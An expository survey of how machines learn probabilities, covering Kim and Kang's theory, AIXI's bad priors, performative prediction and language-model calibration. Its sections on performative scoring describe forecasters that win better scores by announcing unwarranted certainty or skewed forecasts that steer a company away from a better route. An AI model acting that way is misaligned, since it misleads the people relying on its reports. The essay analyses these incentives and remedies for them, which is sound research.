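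Kim's criterion could require the machine to be certain that a last mistake *will* come, or to be certain at some point that it *has* come. The coin machine has only the first kind of certainty. A machine built to be certain that the chance is 0.4 has the second kind, and if the chance happens to be 0.4, it is also right every time. It would therefore pass, although it has learned nothing and is right by luck, which the criterion was supposed to exclude.

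Kim could answer this with Theorem 4.32, which adds that a learner is not assured of a stopping time where none exists. We could take this to mean that the machine must not be certain that the chance is 0.4 when it is 0.2, which excludes the machine built to be certain. But every finite record of tosses is possible under both chances, so this reading also excludes any machine that becomes certain after finitely many tosses, and no machine could then learn a coin's chance by tossing it.

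The chance does not have to stay the same, either. Suppose a joint's chance of failure on day t follows one of two formulas, 0.2 − 0.1/t or 0.4 − 0.1/t. No value ever repeats, so Kim's assumption of recurrence fails. Yet a machine that uses whichever formula is likelier given the data so far will state the exact chance from some day on. Kim's lesson that learners need identically distributed data therefore comes from how the paper sets up the problem.

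The exact announcement is worse for making decisions than the average, even though the average never equals the chance. Suppose three of the first ten tosses land heads. The machine is then 52% sure that the chance is 0.4 and 48% sure that it is 0.2, so its average is about 0.30. Someone offers it a ticket for 35 cents that pays a dollar if the next toss lands heads. The machine declines if it acts on the average, but buys the ticket if it acts on its announcement of 0.4. Buying gains 5 cents on average if the chance is 0.4 and loses 15 cents if it is 0.2, so the expected loss under the machine's original credences is almost 5 cents. After ten tosses, the mean squared error over the two possible chances is about 50% larger for the announcement than for the average.

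### What "directly observes" adds

Both halves of Theorem 4.36 follow mostly from the definitions. If a machine directly observes a true probability, then by definition it has calculated a share of a population, and that share is the true probability, so the machine cannot be wrong.

For the other half, suppose a machine has learned the probability. Kim takes all the events after it stops making mistakes and calls them a population. The share of these events that occur approaches the true probability by the law of large numbers, so the machine counts as observing that probability directly. Any machine that is right from some point on counts as doing so, regardless of what it has looked at.

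The population in this second half is an infinite future, which nobody can count. At any finite time, the machine has only the share so far. If a coin's chance of heads is 0.4, the share of heads can equal 0.4 only when the number of tosses is a multiple of 5. A machine that forecasts the share so far is therefore wrong infinitely often and does not meet Kim's own criterion.

The theorem makes more sense for finite populations. Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, take an example from Roald Dahl's story about Willy Wonka, who hides golden tickets in five chocolate bars. A rich father hires data scientists to track every bar in circulation and every ticket already claimed. If two tickets remained in four million unopened bars, the data scientists would calculate the probability of winning as one in two million, and Kim and Kang would say that the machine had learned the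 true probability.

But the P in Kim's theorem is conditional on all the true facts, including which bars contain the tickets, so the true probability for any particular bar is 0 or 1. One in two million is a probability relative to what a buyer knows. Beebee and Papineau accept that probability as objective, but Kim's assumptions rule it out.

Kim and Kang's main example is language. They imagine an *ideal corpus* containing every word and sentence that people have used to communicate up to some date. They define the true probability of the next word by counting. If "the robot" occurs 20 times in the corpus and "stops" comes next in 6 of them, the probability of "stops" after "the robot" is 0.3. The corpus is finite, so an ideal machine can count all of it and get the true probabilities exactly.

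This target is easy to learn because it is a fact about the past. A sentence nobody has used yet has probability 0 in the corpus, although someone might say it tomorrow. Kim and Kang reply that a speech recognizer only has to identify sentences that someone has already spoken, and they treat the probability of a new sentence as a separate question. That is fair for speech recognition, but a machine that makes decisions needs probabilities for what will happen next. To get those from a corpus, it has to assume that future speakers will resemble past ones.

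### Why Kim and Kang reject convergence

Most convergence results require only that a machine's forecasts approach the true probabilities. Kim and Kang give three arguments that this is not enough for learning.

The argument starts with a stopped clock, which shows the right time twice a day. Someone who reads it at the right moment has a true belief about the time but hasn't learned what time it is. Similarly, a machine may calculate a true probability correctly once, or for the first thousand days, and be wrong from then on. This is a good argument against treating a single correct answer as learning, but a machine whose forecasts converge is unlike a stopped clock, because its errors eventually fall below any threshold we choose and stay there.

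Their second argument uses a process in which an event has probability α on half the days and β on the other half. The share of days on which the event occurs converges to (α + β)/2, but this is not the true probability on any day. The thermometerless robot has this problem. The example shows that a forecaster can learn the overall frequency without learning each day's probability. It is not an objection to forecasts that converge to each day's probability, because the constant forecast (α + β)/2 never gets closer to α or β.

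(The same process is also a counterexample to Theorem 4.17.)

Finally, Kim and Kang argue that the machine cannot solve this problem by sorting the days into two groups, because it would have to know each day's true probability to sort them. They call this viciously circular. They make a similar charge against standard learning theory, which assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. In their view, a machine would have to learn the distribution to know that its data satisfy the assumption.

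The thermometer is a counterexample to the claim about sorting. The robot can use it to separate hot days from cool ones without knowing how likely a failure is on either, and can then learn the two chances from the record. Knowing that some days share the same probability of failure requires less than knowing what that probability is. But Kim and Kang are right that the record alone cannot prove that the days in each group share a probability, so the robot has to assume they do, and that assumption may be wrong.

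Kim and Kang also object to defining learning as getting better at a task. As in Savage's theory, we can change a machine's probabilities without changing its choices by adjusting its utilities to compensate, so we cannot tell from its performance which probabilities it has learned. This problem disappears if the tester fixes the score. Kim and Kang themselves show that it does not arise for a machine trained to maximize the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data.

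Kim and Kang apply their standard to *r-star*, the interest rate at which an economy would be in balance. Economists infer r-star from models because they cannot observe it. Kim and Kang conclude that no machine can learn its true probability, and that none can tell whether an estimate is a good approximation. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The averaging coin machine never learns the chance in their sense, but after 100 typical tosses its forecast is within 0.00001 of it. We can also compare two forecasts by their scores without knowing the chance. Failure to learn r-star exactly is therefore not a good reason to distrust estimates of it, though there may be others.

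### Exact identification without assurance

Other researchers have studied when a machine can identify a probability exactly, without requiring it to detect that it has done so. In 1973, the information theorist Thomas Cover showed that this is possible for a coin if its chance of heads belongs to a countable set, such as the fractions.

A simple method is to list the fractions: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on. After n tosses, the machine outputs the first fraction on the list that lies within n^(−1/3) of the share of heads. Suppose the chance of heads is 2/5. The eight earlier fractions eventually drop out because the margin becomes too small to include them. After 10,000 tosses, for example, the margin is about 0.046, and the nearest earlier fraction, 1/3, is 0.067 away from 2/5. The fraction 2/5 eventually stays within the margin because the random gap between it and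 the share of heads shrinks faster than the margin, roughly as n^(−1/2). With true probability 1, the machine outputs 2/5 from some toss on.

Cover also gave a method for deciding whether the chance is a fraction, the task in the gardener's second game in Belot's example. The method makes finitely many mistakes for every fraction and for almost every irrational number. The exceptions have a total length of 0, but because of them no strategy in that game is safe for every bias.

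In *Identification of Probabilities*, Paul Vitányi and Nick Chater extend exact identification to many other distributions and to processes in which each outcome depends on the one before. Their results require restrictions on how a program can compute or list the candidates. They also show that, for a wide class of dependent sequences, a machine can settle on a computable distribution under which the data are typical. There may be several such distributions, so the machine may settle on one other than P.

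The restrictions on the candidates are essential. In *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues consider coins whose chance of heads can be any computable number. They prove that no single machine can find, for every such coin, a program that computes the exact chance. The list method does not help, because no program can list all and only the programs that successfully compute a number. A machine can still approximate the chance for any of these coins as closely as we like, because the share of heads converges to it.

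The machine cannot tell from any of these methods when its answer has become final. They fail anyone who wants both exact knowledge and a signal that it has arrived, just as the machine with two possible chances does. But they show that a machine can be exactly correct from some point on without a population it can count.

### The revised theory

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* changes Kim and Kang's earlier account. Its *Truth Condition* requires only that a machine's credence converge to the true probability, and the credence no longer has to equal that probability at any finite time. The averaging coin machine meets this condition, although the 2024 papers would exclude it.

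The *Assurance Condition* is now stricter and requires the machine to prove its own convergence in a formal system. Its premises may include the axioms of arithmetic, mathematical definitions and sentences that record the data, such as "it rained today", but not a general assumption about how the data arise, such as that the tosses are independent and have a fixed chance of heads. No finite record can prove such an assumption, and Kim and Kang consider it circular to learn a probability by assuming the structure that the probability describes.

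This removes the ambiguity about assurance, because being certain is no longer enough. A machine built to be certain of 0.4 fails because it cannot derive its certainty from the record. The averaging coin machine also fails, because it can prove that its forecasts converge only by assuming that the chance is always 0.2 or always 0.4. A record of a thousand tosses does not entail that premise, or anything else about the next toss.

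It is therefore hard to see how any machine could meet the new condition for a coin, a joint or the weather. The example that meets it is again the probability of a sentence in a finite ideal corpus, where the record determines the answer.

Kim and Kang also claim that no real machine can approximate a true probability that even an ideal machine cannot learn exactly. They can reserve the word "learning" for what a machine can derive from its record, and the chance of a coin may be unlearnable in that sense. But the averaging machine's forecasts do get close to 0.4 if its assumption about the coin is true, whether or not it can prove that assumption.

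## Probabilities that the machine's own choices affect

A machine that forecasts coin tosses observes every toss, and its forecasts do not affect how the coin lands. But a machine that acts may observe only the results of its own actions, and people may react to its forecasts.

### The route it never takes

Suppose a delivery car can choose between two routes, and a minor crash costs 100. On route A the chance of a crash is 0.05, and the car's credence is also 0.05. On route B the chance is 0.01, but the car's credence is 0.3. By its own credences, the car's expected loss is 5 on A and 30 on B, so it always takes A. About 5% of its trips end in a crash, which matches its credence. It loses 4 more per trip on average than it would on B, but its record includes no trips on B that would show this.

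The truth may even be among the car's hypotheses. Its credence of 0.3 could be the average of two values for B's chance that it considers equally likely, 0.01 and 0.59. If one of these is the true value, the car's credence of 1/2 in it is more than the convergence theorems require. But those theorems guarantee only that the car's forecasts of what it will observe approach the truth, and it never observes a trip on B.

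Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) name this difference in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A set of forecasts, one for each action, is *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that might be taken, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions that have no chance of being taken. The car's forecasts are observationally correct but counterfactually wrong.

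Economists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player in a game does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything it sees happen but may be wrong about what the other players would do if it acted differently. For example, a shop that wrongly expects Sunday opening to start a price war will stay closed on Sundays and never find out.

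### A prior that AIXI cannot escape

A car that considers only the next trip will never try B, but one that plans ahead might get out of this trap. Suppose it considers taking B until the first crash and then going back to A for good. If B's chance of a crash is 0.59, the car's total loss will be about 92 higher on average than if it stayed on A. If the chance is 0.01, its loss will be 4 lower on each trip it makes on B. By the car's credences, the experiment is worthwhile if the car has at least 26 trips ahead of it.

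But planning ahead doesn't help if the credences are bad enough. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI extends Solomonoff's learner from prediction to action. It starts with some credence in every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

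Take any policy that a program can carry out, however poor. Leike and Hutter construct credences that make AIXI follow it.

1. Start with any of the credences that AIXI is allowed to have, and call the resulting forecasts ξ. Now imagine a trap, an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives it no reward ever again once it departs from the policy.
2. Divide the agent's credence between the trap and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. If ε is 0.05, the trap gets about 0.952 and ξ gets 0.048.
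3. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation can change this ratio.
4. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.048, because the trap would give 0 and ξ can promise no more than 1. The agent therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.05 from doing so.

This agent will keep to a policy worth 0.06 even if another action would bring the maximum reward forever. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, and its forecasts about the results of the actions it takes converge on the truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the construction to hypothesis classes that don't contain ξ by pairing each environment with a much more probable variant that punishes any departure from the policy.

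Leike and Hutter also describe credences that make AIXI indifferent. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is a programming language in which every program first scrambles the agent's actions with a key, and all keys are equally likely. AIXI then rates all actions as equally good for its whole life, so its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

### What exploration repairs, and what it costs

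The remedies that Leike and Hutter mention make the agent explore more than it would by acting on its credences alone. The simplest is to act at random now and then. If the car takes B on 1% of its trips, it needs about 300 trips to take B three times, and the probability that all three are crash-free is 0.97. If they are, its credence in a crash on B falls from 0.3 to about 0.048, just below its credence for A, and it switches to B.

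If B's chance had been 0.59, the random trips would have added 0.54 to the car's average loss per trip for as long as it kept making them, which is small compared with the loss of 100 from a crash. Exploring can do much more harm when a mistake is permanent. If AIXI's trap is real, an agent that explores will eventually fall into it, but the agent can't find out whether the trap is real without exploring.

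A machine can sometimes rely on others to explore. The car could use records from other cars on route B to correct its credence of 0.3 without taking any risk itself, provided B is about as safe for it as it was for them. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also avoids unfamiliar actions, but it can let its mentors explore.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Now suppose that a traffic service announces the probability q of a jam on the main road, and that drivers who hear the forecast avoid the road, so that the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.6q. The service can't learn this chance before it makes a forecast, because the chance depends on the forecast. If it announces 0.2, the chance is 0.78, and if it announces 0.78, the chance is about 0.43. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance is 0.5625, the solution of q = 0.9 − 0.6q, which mathematicians call a *fixed point*.

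Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank charges a loan applicant more interest because it thinks she may default, and the extra interest makes her more likely to default. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that results from using a model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

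PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data from D(θ). Stability compares all the models on one model's data, even though each of the others would have produced different data. A stable model can therefore be far from optimal, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the gap in performative risk has no limit.

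A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. If the traffic service starts at 0.2 and always announces the frequency that followed its last forecast, its next forecasts will be 0.78, 0.43, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.59, and their distance from 0.5625 will shrink by 40% each time. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the chance is 1.1 − 1.2q (capped at 0 and 1), the fixed point is 0.5, but the forecasts move away from it and end up alternating between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably curved.

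*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that predictions about people always affect the outcomes they predict. That seems too strong for predictions that nobody hears about or acts on. But in medicine, for instance, the purpose of forecasting a disease is often to prevent it.

### When no forecast comes true

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Herbert Simon answered him with a fixed-point theorem in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. For a single event, the chance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the chance it produces.

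However, responses to a forecast often jump, because people act on thresholds. Suppose the city opens an extra lane whenever the forecast is above 0.5, and the chance of a jam is 0.2 with the lane and 0.8 without it. Any forecast up to 0.5 leads to a chance of 0.8, and any higher forecast leads to a chance of 0.2, so no forecast matches the chance that results. The city's rule makes every forecast wrong, as Oakes's function did, although the city does not intend to prove the service wrong.

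The service can still be calibrated if it randomizes. If it announces 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, jams will occur on about half the days, and the service will pass a test that treats the two forecasts as nearly the same. Perdomo proves that an efficient method can find such forecasts however outcomes respond to them, and can calibrate them within many groups of cases at once. The method runs an online calibration algorithm, then picks at random among the forecasting rules the algorithm used. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise defines stability for random mixtures of models as well as for single ones.

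This is not much use to a driver who knows the city's rule, because each announcement is wrong by about 0.3. Perdomo gives an example in which calibration also worsens the forecaster's own Brier score. The chance is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Calibrated forecasts have to stay around 0.5, where the average Brier score is about 0.25, the worst that any constant forecast can get. A forecast of 0 would lower both the chance and the average score to 0.01.

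The traffic service would do better to say that the probability of a jam is 0.8 if the lane stays closed and 0.2 if it opens. Both statements are true whatever the city does in response, as long as the forecast affects the traffic only through the lane. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast is conditional on something that blocks every path of influence from the forecast to the outcome. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they predict temperatures for different levels of pollution. The inspection robot's credence in a failure was likewise conditional on the robot carrying on.

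Conditional forecasts bring back the delivery car's problem, though. If the city always opens the lane, nobody will ever observe the road without it.

### Do proper scores still reward honesty?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its actual credence, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that people rush to buy petrol when they hear that there may be a shortage, so that announcing a probability of q makes the chance of a shortage 0.3 + 0.6q. A forecast of 0.75 matches the chance it produces, and its average Brier score is 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 1, the chance rises to 0.9 and the average score improves to 0.1. The forecaster therefore gets its best average score by announcing a certainty that it doesn't have, which also makes the shortage more likely.

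The traffic service has a milder version of this incentive. If the chance of a jam is p = 0.9 − 0.6q, its average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q is about 0.545 and p about 0.573. Moving q slightly below the fixed point barely raises the first term, because the error is squared, but it lowers the second term roughly in proportion to the step, because the outcome becomes easier to predict.

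Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is normal. If we pick the response at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is 0, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome. They also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting chance by at most the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 1/2. The traffic service's forecast is off by exactly this maximum, 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027.

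For a yes-or-no event, other scoring rules can make this error as small as we like if we know a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a machine trained with it might forecast badly around 1/2 and well around 2/3. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. In their simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities they led to.

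Conditional forecasts need a different remedy. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast probability of success. Suppose the actions are two delivery routes, with chances of 0.5 and 0.25 that a parcel will arrive on time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the company takes the first route, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for the first route, the company takes the second, and the honest forecast of 0.25 for that route gets a better (lower) average score of about 0.19. The company then delivers half as many parcels on time, and it never tests the false forecast because it doesn't use the first route.

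The company could pay the forecaster according to how many parcels arrive on time, which removes the reason to mislead. The forecaster could still be wrong about the route not taken, and Boeken and colleagues show that no score can prevent this if the company always takes the route that looks best. Alternatively, the company could choose routes at random and divide each score by the probability of the choice. The score for a route chosen one time in 100 then counts 100 times as much, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the company away from that route. This works, but the company must send some parcels by what looks like the worse route. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers another class of scores that discourages manipulation, in a model with audits.

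Training can also remove the incentive to make the world more predictable. If an engineer fits each new forecast to the outcomes of the last one, as in retraining, the forecaster gets no credit for that predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if this process settles, it does so at a fixed point. For a machine that has to make public forecasts, this seems to me better than looking for a cleverer scoring rule.

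### Several forecasts that would come true

In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is q, the chance of a run is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all come true.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average Brier score | Where retraining leads from nearby forecasts |
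|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | to 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | away, to 0.1 or 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | to 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | to 0.9 |

If "correct" means equal to the chance, each of the three probabilities is correct once the newspaper has printed it. More data about banks would not show that one of them was the real probability all along. Comparing accuracy doesn't settle the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 either, because they score the same. An AI built only to maximize its score would announce that a run was certain. Retraining ends at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where it starts.

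The bank's customers do care which true forecast the newspaper prints. Because the choice has consequences, the newspaper should judge it by expected utility and print 0.1. But an owner who had bet against the bank could print 0.9, and nobody could fault the newspaper's forecasting record. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of this research, similarly notes that a firm with enough influence may benefit from steering people towards more profitable behaviour, as well as from predicting them better.

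### Machines that predict their own actions

A machine's credences almost inevitably affect its own next action. Most of the theory avoids this by leaving the machine's actions out of its forecasts, so that Π covers only how the environment responds to each action. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead have an *embedded* agent forecast its own actions along with its observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself.

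For such an agent, the credence that taking route B leads to a crash is Π(B and crash)/Π(B). If the agent assigns probability 0.001 to taking B and 0.0003 to taking B and crashing, this credence is 0.3. If it becomes certain that it will never take B, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

Predicting itself also lets the agent treat its own choices as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of the same program play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the other copy will match its choice with probability r, it expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting, so it cooperates when r is above 5/7. This is the reasoning of *evidential* decision theory. Under *causal* decision theory, the agent should defect, because its choice has no effect on the other copy and it gets more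 by defecting whatever that copy does. Two agents with the same credences about what will happen can therefore calculate different expected utilities. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory, but philosophers still disagree about it.

Agents that predict each other also have difficulty meeting the grain-of-truth condition, which requires each agent to have the other's policy on its list of hypotheses. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's list may change the second agent's best policy to one that is missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy to the first agent's list may then change the first agent's best policy, and so on. The lists have to be a kind of fixed point, where each already contains the policy that is best for an agent using the other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is an idealized predictor that can reason consistently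 about universes containing agents that use it.

If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does about as well as it can according to its own credences. They need to meet further conditions to approach an equilibrium that is best given how similar they really are. For example, suppose each of the two copies is certain that the other will defect regardless of what it does. Both then defect in every round and get 1, and all their forecasts are correct. If one had cooperated, the other would have done the same, and both would have got 3.

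## The credences of language models

The machines in the theorems come with a distribution Π. A *language model*, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces many probabilities, but nobody has labelled any of them as its credences. Its basic output is a probability for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To write an answer, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

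### Four candidate numbers

Suppose a language model runs the inspection robot, and the engineer wants to know the model's credence that the joint will fail today. She could measure it in at least four ways. The results below are invented.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask "Will the joint fail?" and read off the probability of "yes" as the next token | 0.30 |
| Ask for a probability and read the figure that the model writes | 0.05 |
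| Have the model reason and answer 100 times, and count how often it answers "yes" | 0.02 |
| Vary the price of an inspection and see when the robot stops paying | between 0.10 and 0.15 |

The first number may be about text rather than joints. Developers first train a language model to predict what people have written. If many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, a good predictor of text should give "Sydney" some probability after "The capital of Australia is", even if the network has plenty of information about Canberra. The figure in the second row is also text, so the model may write "90%" because people often write that in similar contexts.

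With one-word answers, the share of "yes" over many samples approaches the probability of that token, so the first and third methods agree. They can disagree when the model reasons before it answers. Even then, the share measures how consistently the model picks an answer, which can differ from its credence. An agent with a credence of 0.05 in a failure should answer "no" every time to be right as often as possible, so its share of "yes" would be 0 rather than 0.05. The fourth method has the old problem that choices depend on utilities as well as credences.

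The user's settings also affect the first and third numbers. The main setting is *temperature*, a number T that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. If a network gives "true" a probability of 0.75 and "false" 0.25 at T = 1, it gives "true" 0.90 at T = 0.5 and 0.63 at T = 2. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) suggests using the temperature from training, typically 1, and drawing from all the tokens instead of only the most likely ones.

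That is a sensible convention for a model that has only learned to predict text. But developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that the probabilities of one such model matched the frequencies much better at a temperature of 2.5, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76. An engineer would prefer 0.76, but it is hard to see why greater accuracy would make it the model's own credence.

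### Is there anything to measure?

Keeling and Street ask whether researchers who report a model's "confidence" are describing anything real. They argue that the researchers mean the word literally. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and they worry that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model might have a confidence of its own that differs from the number it gives.

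Whether models do have credences is less clear. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do, but call the evidence inconclusive. The best evidence comes from *probes*, small networks that researchers train to read a language model's internal activity. While the model processes a sentence, a probe can predict better than chance whether the sentence is true. The model must contain information about truth, but that information need not be a belief. A probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. Even evidence that the model believes a sentence would not show that it has a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

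Their last claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. A model's written answer is sampled at random, so a single reported figure depends partly on chance. Averaging over many samples removes this randomness, but nobody has explained why the average should match the credence. Token probabilities have a further problem because they apply to strings of characters rather than to the propositions that credences are about.

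Keeling and Street note that a calibrated signal is enough for some practical purposes, such as warning users about unreliable answers, whether or not it reflects a credence. But if the model makes decisions, an engineer needs to know which number determines them, and that is a reason to take the fourth method seriously.

A model doesn't have to maximize expected utility for this method to work. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Some of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both preferences. Neth argues that such people still have credences, and that we can recover them by asking which of two events they would rather have a prize depend on. An engineer could ask a language model the same question.

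### Tests of coherence

The simplest test of coherence is to ask a model for the probability of an event and of its negation, which should add up to 1. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors. An engineer can also run the test twice, once on the next-token probabilities and once on the figures the model writes. If the two totals differ, the two methods can't be measuring the same credences.

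A model that fails the test is open to a Dutch book. The engineer can prevent this by dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities, so that 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.67 and 0.33. The new numbers are coherent, but they may be no closer to the chances.

Another check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models in the study rarely contradicted themselves, while models retrained on a narrow task often did. This is reassuring about the leading models' answers, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are correct. A model could give the same answer every time and still overstate how likely it is to be right.

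A harder test is whether a model learns as a Bayesian would. Suppose a model, given some tosses of a coin, forecasts heads with probability 0.6. It would forecast 0.8 after another head and 0.5 after a tail, so by its own probabilities its next forecast will average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. By the martingale property, a Bayesian who ignores the order of the tosses must expect the next forecast to average 0.6.

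A model without this property can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a coin toss lands heads, and the model trades tickets at its own probabilities. It now prices a ticket on either of the next two tosses at 60 cents. A bettor buys a ticket on the second toss and sells the model three-tenths of a ticket on the first. After the first toss, he sells his ticket back at the model's new price, which is 80 cents if the toss landed heads and 50 cents if it landed tails. With heads, he gains 20 cents on the second toss's ticket and loses 12 cents on the first's. With tails, he loses 10 cents on the second's and gains 18 cents on the first's, so he makes 8 cents either way.

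Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) based statistical tests on the property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They had models continue a series of data by drawing from their own forecasts, then checked whether the forecasts drifted. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that these models did not learn from examples in their prompts by Bayesian updating.

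The models' token probabilities still satisfy the axioms, because multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together always gives a coherent distribution over texts, just as multiplying daily forecasts does. By that distribution, the coin has a 0.68 probability of landing heads on the second toss. The model's mistake is to treat two tosses of the same coin differently. The tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

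### Calibration on exam questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The researchers labelled the options with letters and read off the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, but replacing an option with "none of the above" made their calibration worse. In another test, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where the predictions were often miscalibrated.

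OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that further training can make a model's calibration worse. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model trained only to predict text had an expected calibration error of 0.007. This error is the average gap between the probability of an answer and the share of such answers that were right. After training on human feedback, it was 0.074, about ten times as large. In the same year, Katherine Tian and colleagues tested chat models on three sets of questions and found that the confidence the models stated in words was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the error.

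*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported much worse figures on 2,500 very difficult questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Every model in the initial tests had a calibration error above 70%, so models that got nearly everything wrong were still confident.

The choice of questions exaggerates this overconfidence. The creators kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer. Under Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster is certain of its calibration only on cases picked without seeing the outcomes. That condition was not met here, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong. But a model could have detected that the questions were unusually hard and lowered its confidence, so the selection does not excuse all of the error.

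### Why training may reward confident guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation of confident errors with the first stage of training. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday. The best forecast gives each date a probability of about 1/365, and a model that does so is calibrated. But a date drawn at random from this distribution will almost always be wrong. The false statement comes from turning calibrated probabilities into a single answer. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

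Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a credence of c in its best guess, its expected score is c for guessing and 0 for answering "I don't know", so guessing gives the higher expected score even if c is 0.01.

They propose telling the model that an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from guessing is then

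c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when c is above t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Results that OpenAI published with the paper show how much the choice of score matters. On a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly ahead on the usual score, which counts only correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

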